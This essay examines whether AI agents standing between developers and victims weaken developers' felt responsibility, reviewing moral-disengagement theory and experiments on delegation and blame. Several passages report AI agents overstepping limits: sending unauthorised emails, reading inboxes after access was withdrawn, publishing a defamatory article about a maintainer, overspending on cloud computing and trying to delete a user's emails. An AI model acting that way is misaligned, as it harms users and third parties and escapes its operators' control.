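# Do automated intermediaries reduce the moral responsibility developers feel for downstream harm?

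## Feeling responsible for harm done through a machine

People who build AI agents seldom hurt anyone directly. An agent, or agentic system, is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as an email account or a payment card, with little human direction at each step. The damage an agent does is usually downstream harm, which occurs after the developer has released the agent and results from its actions or from how others use it. The agent is an automated intermediary between the developer's choice and the harm, meaning a machine or program that determines part of the outcome. Philosophers have worried since at least the 1990s that such machines make it too easy for people to escape responsibility, and psychologists and economists have since tested parts of that worry. The questions here are whether this distance lowers the responsibility developers feel,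 and whether developers who feel less responsible make laxer safety choices.

### A case

Suppose an engineer at a software firm builds an office assistant that can read a customer's inbox, send email and pay bills. The firm rents the underlying language model from an AI company. The engineer makes the assistant ask for approval before any payment above $500 but not before sending email, because testers complained about constant prompts. A furniture shop buys the assistant, and a clerk tells it to sort out the late deliveries. The assistant misreads an old thread and concludes that a small upholstery supplier has gone out of business. It writes to the supplier's other customers to ask whom they use now, and places three orders of $450 with a rival. Two of those customers cancel their contracts with the supplier, who has never heard of the engineer.

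The engineer can blame someone or something else at nearly every step. The AI company trained the model that misread the thread. A product manager wanted fewer prompts. The shop connected the assistant to its whole inbox and kept the default settings. The clerk gave a vague instruction and never checked the sent folder. The model picked the recipients and the wording, and might have read the thread correctly on another run. The two customers could have telephoned. All of this may be true, but the engineer also chose the default that let the emails go out without anyone seeing them first.

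*Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, reports that a personal assistant in private testing sent emails without its users' consent and kept reading their inboxes after they had withdrawn access. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a defamatory article about Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the open-source plotting library Matplotlib, who had rejected its code. The agent's anonymous operator ran it on the agent software OpenClaw and rotated between several AI models. He said he had neither commissioned nor read the article but apologised for it anyway, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

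### Feeling responsible, getting the blame, being responsible

That apology seems to contradict the disclaimer unless we separate three meanings of "responsible". Felt responsibility is how far a person sees an outcome as theirs to answer for, and researchers look for it in self-ratings, guilt or a sense of obligation. Attributed responsibility is how far other people hold the person answerable, and researchers look for it in ratings of blame or in punishment. The third meaning is whether the person is in fact responsible, a moral question that researchers can't settle with either measure.

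An engineer's feeling of responsibility, the blame she gets from others, and her actual responsibility can each decrease without the others. If she changes jobs and never learns of the upholsterer, she feels nothing, though her part in the harm is the same and the upholsterer's lawyer may still be trying to find her. If the local paper runs the story as one about a rogue AI, readers may blame the machine while she still feels guilty about the default. If it turns out that the shop ignored a written warning and disabled an approval step she built, she is less responsible than everyone thought, but she may go on feeling guilty.

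In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible actions, and support software left six, four, two or only one of them available. The last emergency always ended in a crash. People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, while people with two felt about as responsible as people with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups, so the people who felt less responsible did not shift that responsibility to the developer.

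Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, found that participants treated people more leniently after bad results if those people had relied on an algorithm rather than a human. Participants could delegate a puzzle task, on which a third party's pay depended, to either one, and could later punish or reward each other's decisions. They were no more willing to delegate to the algorithm than to a human, though, and seem not to have expected the leniency.

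The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists three conditions for being responsible that most accounts share. The person must have contributed causally to the outcome with some control over it, known or been able to consider what might follow, and been free to act otherwise. The engineer clearly contributed, but her control was partial because she set limits and defaults and did not word any of the emails. The knowledge condition is harder to apply. She could not have foreseen this email to these customers, but she could easily have foreseen that an assistant free to write and send emails would eventually tell a stranger something false.

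Pivotality is how much an outcome depends on one person's choice. If any colleague would have picked the same default, the engineer was hardly pivotal and may feel less responsible for that reason, whether or not the feeling is justified.

### How people switch off self-blame

The most widely used account of how feelings of responsibility weaken comes from the psychologist Albert Bandura. He argues that people mostly keep to their moral standards because they expect to condemn themselves if they do not. But people can switch off this self-blame while keeping the standards, which Bandura calls moral disengagement. *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, 2002) describes eight ways they do this.

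- Moral justification presents the harmful conduct as serving a worthy purpose.
- Euphemistic labelling gives the conduct a harmless name, or a grammar in which nobody does anything.
- Advantageous comparison sets the conduct beside something worse.
- Displacement of responsibility treats the outcome as the doing of someone or something else, typically a superior who gave the order.
- Diffusion of responsibility lets each person feel less responsible because many others contributed or could have acted.
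- Disregard or distortion of consequences keeps the harm out of view, plays it down or disputes the evidence for it.
- Dehumanisation strips the victims of human qualities.
- Attribution of blame makes the victims, or the circumstances, the cause of what happened to them.

An automated intermediary most plausibly sets off displacement, diffusion and disregard of consequences, though none of these fits as neatly as it first appears.

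In Bandura's examples, people displace responsibility upward, as when soldiers and prison staff say they followed orders. An AI agent takes instructions from the engineer, so her excuse would have to be "it decided" rather than "they told me to". Her position is closer to that of the superiors Bandura describes, who avoid asking obvious questions so that they do not learn what they would rather not know. An engineer who never samples the assistant's outgoing mail can later say truthfully that she had no idea what it was sending. This is plausible deniability, the ability to say, to oneself or to others, that one did not intend or cause the bad outcome. The engineer can also displace responsibility upward to her own manager.

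Dividing labour diffuses responsibility. Each subtask looks harmless, and people focus on the details of their own job and lose sight of what the whole is for. Bandura's example is the arms dealer Frank Terpil, whose business depended on manufacturers, warehouse operators, shippers, licence brokers and banks, all of whom could think of themselves as decent practitioners of a trade. Software firms divide labour just as finely, and did so long before AI, which makes it hard to attribute diffusion to the machine. A fair test has to hold the number of people constant and vary only whether a machine is involved.

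People can disregard consequences and do harm more easily when the suffering is out of sight and comes later or somewhere else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that designers of automated decision systems rarely see what their decisions do to the people affected, sometimes years later. But Bandura cites a 1970 experiment suggesting that even a strong sense of personal responsibility restrains people only weakly when they cannot see their victims. If so, distance could weaken an engineer's restraint without making her feel less responsible, and a survey of her feelings would not detect the change.

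Bandura also observed that disengagement comes easiest to people in the middle of a hierarchy, who neither make the decision nor carry it out. These intermediaries are human, unlike the automated ones above, but an engineer who receives a specification from a manager and passes it on to a program that acts is in a similar position. He also distinguished duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's work. A conscientious engineer can feel a strong duty to her superiors but little accountability for the effects of her work, and researchers whose questionnaire covers only whether she feels responsible for her work will not be able to tell the two apart.

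There is some reason for caution about the list of eight mechanisms. In *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996) gave 799 schoolchildren near Rome a 32-item scale with four items for each mechanism. The answers formed one factor rather than eight. Moral justification and vilifying victims seemed to contribute most to aggression and delinquency, ahead of displacement and diffusion of responsibility, which a machine would be expected to trigger. Children's aggression is very different from releasing software, but the result suggests that developers who feel untroubled may feel that way because they believe the product does good, and that the machine in between may have little to do with it.

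### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The claim that computing in particular encourages people to disown responsibility for harm predates today's agents. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applied them to machine learning.

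The first barrier is "many hands". No one person at a software firm answers for all the decisions, separate groups write separate modules, the finished system depends on other systems, and hardware adds its own faults. When something goes wrong, it is hard to say whose act it was. A standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and neglected accident reports all played a part, and the investigators, Leveson and Turner, found it hard to blame any single person. Machine learning adds more hands, as Cooper and colleagues point out, because developers build on models that other companies trained for no particular use. The engineer's rented model is an example.

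Nissenbaum's second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard. This habit has become more acceptable with statistical systems, which are expected to make some errors. If a firm announces that its skin cancer detector is right 94% of the time, it can treat each missed cancer as part of the expected 6%. The third barrier is the computer as scapegoat. People blame the machine and stop looking for the humans behind it, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The last barrier is ownership without liability, where software companies keep the rights to a product but use the terms of service to disclaim liability for the damage it causes.

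Nissenbaum wrote about a society in which no one takes responsibility for harm, whether out of honest puzzlement or evasion. Her conceptual argument gives good reasons to expect that developers will feel less responsible, but she did not measure whether they do.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that nobody is responsible for what some machines do, so there is no responsibility to evade. He ties responsibility to control. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that specifies what it will do, and the manual passes control from the maker to the operator. If the machine behaves as specified, the operator is responsible for the results; otherwise the maker is. A machine that keeps learning in use has no such fixed specification. Matthias imagines an adaptive elevator that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The maker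 could not have predicted this, because the elevator had been adjusting itself to the building's traffic, and the operator did nothing wrong. As programming methods develop, the programmer turns from a coder into a "creator of software organisms". An autonomous agent also acts where its creator cannot see it, and the creator may not hear of a fault until long afterwards.

Matthias concedes in a footnote that the maker might still be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warning of the danger. So the responsibility gap, if there is one, covers the machine's particular wrong move and not the decision to put it on the market. For the engineer, that decision is most of what matters, since she and her firm decided to ship the assistant and to give it that default. Also, if an agent's model stays fixed after release, the part of Matthias's argument about learning fits it less well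 than the part about acting out of sight.

Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. In *'It wasn't me'*, a study of programmers, Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024) cite Daniel Tigard, who holds that the gap disappears once we allow for several kinds of moral responsibility, and Joanna Bryson, who holds that people are responsible for losing control of something they made. Román Almánzar and colleagues add that sharing responsibility with a team does not cancel anyone's own share. A developer who believes in the gap may still feel less responsible, whether or not it exists.

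### Which person, and which step

Developers meet automated intermediaries in different positions. The engineer in the case ships an agent. She makes her choices months ahead, for people she will never meet, as one employee among many. A developer who uses a coding agent, a program that writes and changes software on instruction, has the machine at an earlier point, between the developer and the code, and can still read, test or reject what it produces before anyone else runs it. A user who delegates a task hands a choice to a program that then acts on the user's behalf. (Delegation has the same sense below when the delegate is a person or a simple device.)

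Users who delegate a task to an agent often bear the damage too. InfoQ (2026) describes an operator who gave an agent full access to a cloud account and a deadline for scanning a hobbyist network. The agent rented far more computing power than the job needed, and a day later the operator found a charge of $6,531.30. The AI Incident Database (2026), which lists developer, deployer and harmed party separately, has an entry on an OpenClaw agent that tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta. The entry names Yue as both a deployer and one of those harmed.

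Most experiments study users who delegate to a machine, rather than the developers who build it. Many adapt the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and another must accept the division, by letting the first person delegate the task to a program. The participant typically decides about one recipient, finishes within an hour and keeps whatever the recipient loses. None of this is true of developers, whose greater distance from the harm might reduce their feeling of responsibility more than in the laboratory. But developers also understand the system far better than participants do and have professional reputations to protect, so the experiments could understate or overstate the reduction.

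The claim that automated intermediaries make developers careless depends on two links. The first is that a developer feels less responsible for harm when a machine stands between her and the victim. The second is that feeling less responsible leads her to take more risks, such as testing less, dropping the approval step, raising the spending limit or shipping a month early. An experiment in which people behave worse when acting through a machine does not establish either link, since they might feel as responsible as before but expect a lighter punishment. Bandura and colleagues acknowledged this problem in the early laboratory work on moral disengagement. Experimenters had set up the conditions and recorded the cruelty, but they had no measure of the step in between, so they presumed that it occurred.

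## Experiments in which harm passes through other people

Psychologists and economists studied human go-betweens for decades before they studied machines, and most of the machine experiments use the older designs. A human go-between puts distance between the decision and the harm, as a program does, but also gives the decision-maker somebody else to blame. If having someone to blame matters more than distance, the experiments with human go-betweens will overstate the effect of a machine.

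### Bystanders, supervisors and the person at the switch

The idea that responsibility weakens as more people share it owes much to an experiment on helping. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put 72 New York students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, which the students believed were fellow participants. One speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and, on their second turn, began to choke and beg for help. Darley and Latané timed how long students took to leave the room and report the seizure. Among those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% reported it before the victim's microphone went dead, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four were.

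Darley and Latané concluded that the presence of others had reduced the students' feelings of personal responsibility, but they did not measure those feelings directly. Afterwards the students ticked which of 15 listed thoughts had crossed their minds, and their answers did not differ with group size. Those who had believed others were listening said this had not affected what they did. Many of the students who stayed put had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Darley and Latané also suggested that each person in a crowd may expect a smaller share of the blame, or may suppose that someone else is already helping. Supposing that someone else is helping is a belief about the facts, and a person could hold it with their conscience intact.

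A victim can be just as likely to get help when each bystander is less likely to give it. If each of n listeners independently reports the fit with probability p, the victim gets help with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This gives 85% with a lone listener, 86% with two listeners at 62% each, and 84% with five at 31% each. However, the victim with five listeners waited longer. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had acted, but none of the students who thought four others could hear had done so. Similarly, five colleagues who can each hold back a release may together catch most problems even if each checks less carefully, as long as they do not all miss the same thing.

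In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) pooled results from more than 7,700 participants and found that people were less likely to help when others were present, by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. The story that prompted the research is less well supported. Darley and Latané began from newspaper reports that at least 38 neighbours had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese and done nothing, but Manning, Levine and Collins (2007) searched the archives and found no evidence for that account.

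Unlike participants in the seizure experiment, the students in Bandura, Underwood and Fromson (1975) believed they were causing harm. They acted as supervisors who punished a group's bad decisions with electric shocks, which were not real, and they chose the strength. Some believed they alone determined the shock, while others believed they shared the decision with fellow supervisors. The students also heard the group described in humane, neutral or dehumanising terms. They chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility, but dehumanising descriptions had a bigger effect than sharing did. When the group was described in humane terms, they chose mild shocks whether or not they shared the decision. The effect of how students saw their victims is consistent with the later results from Roman schoolchildren.

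One variation of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, run at Yale in 1961 and 1962, comes closer to the engineer's position because another person worked the switch. In the experiments, an experimenter told members of the public to give stronger and stronger shocks, up to 450 volts, to a "learner", who was an actor and received none. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, reanalysed 21 of Milgram's 23 conditions. In the baseline, where participants heard the learner scream from another room, 25 of 40 continued to the end. When somebody else gave the shocks and participants only read out the word pairs the learner had to memorise, 37 of 40 did.

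Haslam and colleagues list indirectness among eight factors that affected obedience, but this adds little to Milgram's raw numbers, since only that one condition of 40 people was indirect. That condition also differed from the baseline because the person at the switch was a confederate, secretly working with Milgram, who went along with the orders. In another condition, confederates pressed the participant to obey but did not take over the switch, and 29 of 40 participants continued to the end. Some of the rise from 25 to 37 may therefore be due to having a companion who obeyed. In Australia, Kilham and Mann (1974) found that 54% of people who relayed the orders continued to the end, compared with 28% of those who carried them out.

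Milgram thought that people under orders enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes. This is close to what Bandura calls displacement of responsibility. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* describes other psychologists' explanations, in which responsibility plays no part. People may avoid openly defying an authority because others would think badly of them. They may be too surprised to object, or they may carry on with what they have started.

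Attempts to replicate Milgram's work have had mixed results, according to Haslam and colleagues, and archival researchers have found troubling discrepancies between his public account and what he did in the laboratory. But a later experiment, reported in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, also found high obedience, with 35 of 40 people pressing all ten shock buttons. In Milgram's laboratory, people's willingness to give the maximum shock depended heavily on being ordered to. When participants set the level themselves, only one of 40 went to the maximum. His results therefore apply better to an engineer who passes on a manager's specification than to one who chooses a default on her own.

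### Hiring someone else to be selfish

Money games have no authority figure, and participants keep what they take. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) had dictators play repeatedly, either dividing money with a recipient themselves or hiring an agent to do it. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Dictators could choose which agent to hire, so they could find a selfish one without asking for selfishness. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) summarise the explanation as diffusion of responsibility, in which the dictator feels less responsible and the agent feels that he is just carrying out orders.

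Bartling and Fischbacher wanted to know whom the victims would blame. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, consisting of a dictator, a deputy and two recipients, with 20 points to divide. A fair split gave everyone 5 points. An unfair split gave the dictator and the deputy 9 each and the recipients 1 each. The dictator could choose either split or delegate the choice to the deputy, who then had to decide. One randomly chosen recipient could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the others. Recipients had stated in advance what they would do in every possible situation. Each point was worth 3 Swiss francs, about $2.40 at the time.

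Most students played once, in one version of the game. In some versions the dictator could not delegate, or the recipients could not punish. In another, the dictator could delegate only to a computerised die with a known 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. In another, the dictator could choose the fair split or delegate, but could not choose the unfair split directly. The table shows how many points recipients took away on average when the split was unfair.

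| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the dictator | Points taken from the deputy |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The dictator delegated and the deputy chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The dictator delegated to the die | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| The dictator could only be fair or delegate, and the deputy chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Dictators escaped more than two thirds of the punishment by delegating to a person. Many seem to have expected this, since 56% delegated when recipients could punish, compared with 17% when they could not. Delegating also earned dictators the most, an expected 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. In a ten-round version, recipients did not learn to recognise delegation as a way to avoid punishment, and dictators delegated more often in the last five rounds than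 in the first five.

The option to delegate hardly hurt recipients, however. With punishment possible, 63% of groups ended with the fair split when dictators could not delegate and 61% when they could, because most deputies who got to decide chose fairly. This result is very different from Hamman and colleagues', most likely because Bartling and Fischbacher's dictators could not choose their deputies. Delegation probably does the most harm when people can choose a delegate who will do what they would rather not do themselves.

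Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022), in *Receiving Credit*, repeated the main version online with American students. Recipients again took fewer points from dictators who delegated (1.00, compared with 1.96 from those who chose the unfair split directly), and most from whoever had made the choice. But only 12% of dictators delegated when recipients could punish, compared with 10% in a version without punishment or reward. The shift in blame therefore seems fairly robust, but people may not reliably take advantage of it. The study also let recipients give rewards, and dictators who delegated got less credit for a fair split. People who expect their decision to turn out well therefore have a reason to make it themselves.

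### How much an action raised the odds

To explain the punishments, Bartling and Fischbacher proposed that people are responsible for an outcome to the extent that their move made it more likely. The calculation starts from how an observer believes people usually play. Let u be the share of dictators who choose the unfair split themselves, d the share who delegate, and b the share of deputies who choose the unfair split when they get to decide.

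Before anyone moves, the chance of an unfair split is u + db. If the dictator delegates, it becomes b, and if the deputy then chooses the unfair split, it becomes 1. The dictator has therefore raised the chance by b − (u + db) and the deputy by 1 − b. Dividing each figure by the total rise, 1 − (u + db), gives the two shares of responsibility:

- dictator's share = (b − u − db) / (1 − u − db)
- deputy's share = (1 − b) / (1 − u − db)

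If delegating lowered the chance of an unfair split, the dictator's share of the responsibility is zero and the deputy's is one. Moves by chance do not count, on the assumption that only people can be responsible. If the split is fair, nobody is responsible for unfairness.

The students' choices give an example. Of 36 dictators in the main version, six chose the unfair split and 20 delegated, and eight of the 20 deputies then chose the unfair split. So u is 0.17, d is 0.56, b is 0.40, and the chance of an unfair split before the dictator chooses is 0.39. Delegating raises it to 0.40, and a deputy who then chooses the unfair split raises it to 1. The dictator's share is 0.01/0.61, or about 2%, and the deputy's is 98%. Delegating barely changed the odds because deputies were about as likely to choose the unfair split as dictators who decided for themselves.

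The result depends heavily on b, the share of deputies who choose the unfair split. If b were 90% and nothing else changed, the initial chance of an unfair split would be 0.67. The dictator would raise it by 0.23 and the deputy by 0.10, so the dictator's share of the responsibility would be 70%. On this measure, people who hand a decision to a delegate they know to be unreliable keep most of the responsibility for the outcome.

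The measure accounted for 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 21% for a measure based only on whether the split was unfair and 29% for one based on how unkind each player's intentions were. But it underestimates how much recipients punished dictators who delegated. It implies that recipients would take 2% of their points from these dictators, but they took a quarter. Part of this punishment may be indiscriminate anger, since recipients also took 0.75 points from deputies who had made no decision.

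When a dictator uses the die, the measure assigns the dictator either all of the responsibility or none, because a die cannot be responsible. If an observer thinks that dictators who decide for themselves are unfair less than 40% of the time, then using the die raised the chance of an unfair split and the dictator has all of the responsibility; if the observer thinks they are unfair more often than that, the dictator has none. Bartling and Fischbacher asked a separate group of students what they expected, and exactly half fell on each side, so the average share is one half. As that average would suggest, recipients took an intermediate number of points from dictators who used the die, 2.98 compared with 4.64 from those who chose the unfair split directly in the same version.

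In this calculation, the responsibility of an engineer who releases an AI agent depends heavily on whether the agent counts as a second player or as a die. A second player can bear most of the responsibility, but if the agent is a die, all of it stays with the people, provided that the release made the harm more likely. Whether an agent is a player or a die can't be determined from the mathematics.

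### Deputies without power, and firms with clean hands

Dictators can be punished less when harm passes through an intermediary, even if the intermediary could not have prevented it. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman (2011) in which a dictator could share $10 with a recipient or take some or all of the money and leave an intermediary to share the rest. If the dictator took everything, the intermediary had nothing to share. An onlooker who saw every move and could punish only the dictator still punished less in that case than when the dictator kept the money without involving the intermediary.

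Oexl and Grossman (2013) ran an even harder test, in which a dictator who delegated also removed the fair split, so the intermediary could choose only between two unfair ones. By the responsibility measure, the dictator should get all the blame, because delegating makes an unfair outcome certain. Recipients still punished dictators who delegated less than those who chose selfishly themselves, and they punished intermediaries who had no fair option more than intermediaries whose dictator had decided directly. This extra punishment of the intermediary disappeared when the intermediary could only start a random draw between the two unfair splits.

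People apparently blamed an intermediary for making even a meaningless choice, but not for triggering a random draw. This matters for agents based on language models because they visibly make choices. If people react to the office assistant as they did to Oexl and Grossman's intermediary, its choice of wording may distract them from the default the engineer set.

In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) examined the same tendency in judgements about firms. In one of their stories, a drug company sells a cancer drug that barely makes a profit. In one version it raises the price from $3 to $9 a pill, and in the other it sells the rights to a smaller company that raises the price to $15. People who read only one version judged the company more harshly for raising the price itself, although patients paid less that way. People who compared the two versions side by side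 judged it more harshly for selling the rights.

Further experiments in the paper suggest that, when people judge quickly, they fail to consider the motives of someone who acts indirectly. When they reflect, they still judge that person less harshly, but only to the extent that acting indirectly suggests the person knew less about the result or had less control over it.

### When a group decides

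Responsibility can also spread among people who vote. In a game by Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2015), three people voted in turn for a fair or an unfair split among a group of six, and the majority decided. Recipients most heavily punished the pivotal voter, whose vote completed the unfair majority. When the votes were unfair, fair, unfair, for example, recipients took 1.68 points from the first voter and 2.39 from the third.

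In *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, Kraus (2026) ran a modified version of the experiment with 270 people in Hamburg and could not reproduce this result. After the same three votes, recipients took 2.67 points from the first voter and 2.01 from the third. Across all unfair outcomes, they took 2.30 points from the first person to vote for the unfair split and 1.82 from the pivotal voter.

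Kraus had changed several things at once. One of the two splits was preselected and became a person's vote if they did nothing for 30 seconds. In some sessions, people with better school grades got to vote. Recipients also reacted to real votes as they came in, whereas in the original they had to plan for every possible sequence. Any of these changes might have drawn attention to the person who started it. The preselected split is the most interesting for software, because people usually judge harm from inaction less severely than harm from action. It affected how much recipients punished pivotal voters, but that effect vanished once Kraus accounted for the other motives for punishment.

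A third experiment supports the original result. Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues (2022), in *Blame and Praise*, used five voters and five recipients. On average, recipients punished people for voting unfairly and punished them more if their vote was pivotal, but not for being first. Recipients differed widely, though. Some hardly punished anyone, some concentrated on the pivotal voter, and others punished everyone who had voted for the unfair split. A somewhat different mix of recipients might therefore change who gets the most blame on average. The study also found that voters partly anticipated how recipients would punish, and sometimes left the decisive vote to someone else to avoid the blame.

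Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, studied people's choices rather than blame. Participants could take money and have a mouse killed, or refuse the money and save the mouse. Some decided alone about one mouse, while others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, where eight mice died if even one person took the money. Significantly more people took the money in the groups, and their beliefs about how likely their own choice was to decide the outcome explained much of the difference. The pattern was the same when the decision concerned a charity instead of mice.

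People in the groups may have felt less responsible, but they may also have calculated that refusing was unlikely to save any mice. If each of the other seven has a 40% chance of taking the money, the chance that all seven refuse is 0.6⁷, or about 3%. Refusing then saves 0.2 mice on average, compared with one mouse for a person deciding alone. Someone who cared only about the number of mice would therefore have less reason to refuse in a group, even if they felt just as responsible. Similarly, an engineer who thinks "if I don't ship this, someone else will" may be rationalising, or she may have estimated correctly that her refusal would change little.

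### Less guilt, or less blame from others

The punishments in these games show whom recipients blame, but not whether dictators who delegate feel less guilty or just expect to be punished less. Bandura did not always distinguish between the two. In a Stanford News release, he said that people who do reprehensible things "intentionally diffuse or displace responsibility in ways that escape blame", which sounds more like a strategy for dealing with other people than a way of easing one's conscience.

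The most direct evidence in the money games comes from dictators who delegated when nobody could punish them. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, only six of 35 did so. They would have earned more on average by choosing the unfair split themselves, because a deputy might choose the fair one. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that such people want the money without having to see themselves as greedy. We would expect this behavior if delegation relieves guilt, but six people is a small sample, and some of them may have been confused or indifferent. Many more dictators delegated once recipients could punish, which is better evidence that people delegate to avoid blame from others.

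Emilie Caspar and her co-workers study the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's actions, in people who give and follow orders. They ask people to estimate the time between an action and its effect, which people tend to judge shorter when they feel more in control. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) had volunteers take turns as a commander, an agent under orders and a victim who received painful shocks. The agents' sense of agency was lower under orders than when they chose freely, but the commanders' sense of agency fell too, so the agency that agents lost did not pass to the commanders.

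In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), participants earned a little money for each real, mildly painful shock they had someone else deliver. Sometimes they decided freely, and sometimes they relayed the experimenter's order. Brain regions associated with empathy responded equally to the victim's pain in both roles, but less than in people who gave the shocks themselves. The scans of that comparison group came from an earlier experiment. Only 23 of the 40 new participants had usable scans, largely because 12 had ordered too few shocks to analyse. The participants who most disliked hurting people were probably among those excluded.

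A second study in the same paper found no difference in the sense of agency between people who gave orders and people who relayed them, whether a human or a simple robot delivered the shock. One brain response to the victim's pain was stronger when the robot delivered the shock, the opposite of what one would expect if machines made it easier to ignore suffering. None of this measures felt responsibility itself, which the 2022 paper describes as related to the sense of agency but more explicit and social. A commander could have a weak sense of agency over a button press and still feel terrible about the shock.

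One older experiment suggests that another person relieves people of responsibility more than a random process does. In Charness (2000), participants in the role of workers received a wage and chose how much effort to make, with more effort benefiting the employer. As Bartling and Fischbacher describe it, workers were more generous when a random process had set the wage than when a neutral third party had. Charness argued that workers who get a random wage have to accept full responsibility for how the money is finally divided, because nobody else has made a decision about it.

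## Experiments in which chance decides who is harmed

Bartling and Fischbacher used a die to study whom recipients blame. A die can also help show how people feel and behave when something stands between them and a victim. It has no mind, so if people feel less responsible when a die settles the outcome, the reason can't be that they see it as another decision-maker. That explanation is harder to rule out with a computer program.

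Chance is an imperfect control because it also makes the harm less certain. Someone who accepts a 50% risk of hurting a stranger has arguably done less wrong than someone who hurts the stranger for sure. Experimenters therefore have to distinguish a reasonable response to lower odds from the use of chance as an excuse.

### A computer that may cut in

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) used a game in which a dictator could either take $5 and leave the recipient $5, or take $6 and leave the recipient $1. In the baseline version, 74% of dictators chose the fair split, although the game was anonymous and the recipient could not respond.

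In another version, a computer could cut in at a random moment and choose for any dictator who had not yet decided, picking either split with equal probability. The recipient saw the result but not who had chosen it. *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room* (Van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues, 2010), which later reused the design, explains that the timer left ample time for anyone who wanted to decide. Even so, the computer cut off seven of the 29 dictators. Of the other 22, ten (45%) chose the fair split, compared with 74% in the baseline. Including the computer's choices, 59% of the outcomes were unfair, compared with 26% in the baseline.

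The timer gave dictators plausible deniability in two ways. A dictator who quickly took the $6 could hope that the recipient would suspect the computer. This excuse was weak because, judging by the percentages, dictators themselves chose 12 of the 17 unfair splits. A dictator who waited could say truthfully, even in private, that the computer had decided. Waiting earned $5.50 on average, less than the $6 from choosing the unfair split, so some of the seven may have given up a little money to avoid making the selfish choice. Others may have been slow or indifferent.

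Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Fear of punishment cannot explain the drop in fair choices, because the recipients could not punish anyone. Shame in front of the recipient could still explain it, and choices alone don't show how responsible the dictators felt.

In another version, dictators did not know whether taking the $6 would leave the recipient with $1 or $5, but they could find out for free by clicking a button. Spiekermann (2013) reports in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* that 44% did not click, and 86% of those took the $6. Among dictators who clicked and learned that taking the $6 would hurt the recipient, only 25% took it. An engineer who never samples her assistant's outgoing mail is in much the same position as a dictator who does not click. Spiekermann also offers a kinder interpretation,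 that some people sincerely believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know somebody will otherwise lose.

The excuse seems to work less well for people who owe the other person something. Van der Weele and colleagues added the same timer to two games in which people could repay a partner who had trusted them with money or punish one who had taken money from them. People repaid and punished about as often with the timer as without it, and let the computer make only two of 256 decisions. In *Actions and the Self*, however, 47 of 117 people who repaid a partner exploited the possibility that the repayment might fail by chance. An engineer may feel that she owes something to the furniture shop that pays for her assistant, but the upholsterer is a stranger to her, as the recipient is to the dictator in a dictator game.

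*Wigglers and the Willing*, a larger study run and replicated in Colombia and the United States, found that a sizable minority of people exploited plausible deniability. They gained only small sums by doing so, especially in the United States.

### Flipping a coin and ignoring it

The psychologist Daniel Batson studied what people do with a random device that they control. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson and colleagues, 1997) reports experiments in which students had to assign themselves to one of two tasks and a fictitious participant to the other. One task offered rewards and the other was dull. When the experimenters did not mention morality, 16 of 20 students took the better task.

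In another study, students could flip a coin to decide who got the better task. Ten of the 20 flipped it, and nine of them ended up with the better task, the same number as among the ten who did not flip. If all ten had obeyed a fair coin, the chance of nine or more winning would have been about 1%. Most of those who lost the flip must have ignored the result, flipped again, or decided afterwards which side counted as a win.

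Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, labelled the coin so that nobody could misread the result, and the assignments were still unfair. The assignments became fair when the experimenters made participants more self-aware, which led them to compare their behaviour with their standards. But if the experimenters had not first brought moral standards to mind, self-awareness made people behave worse, and they adjusted their standards to fit what they had done.

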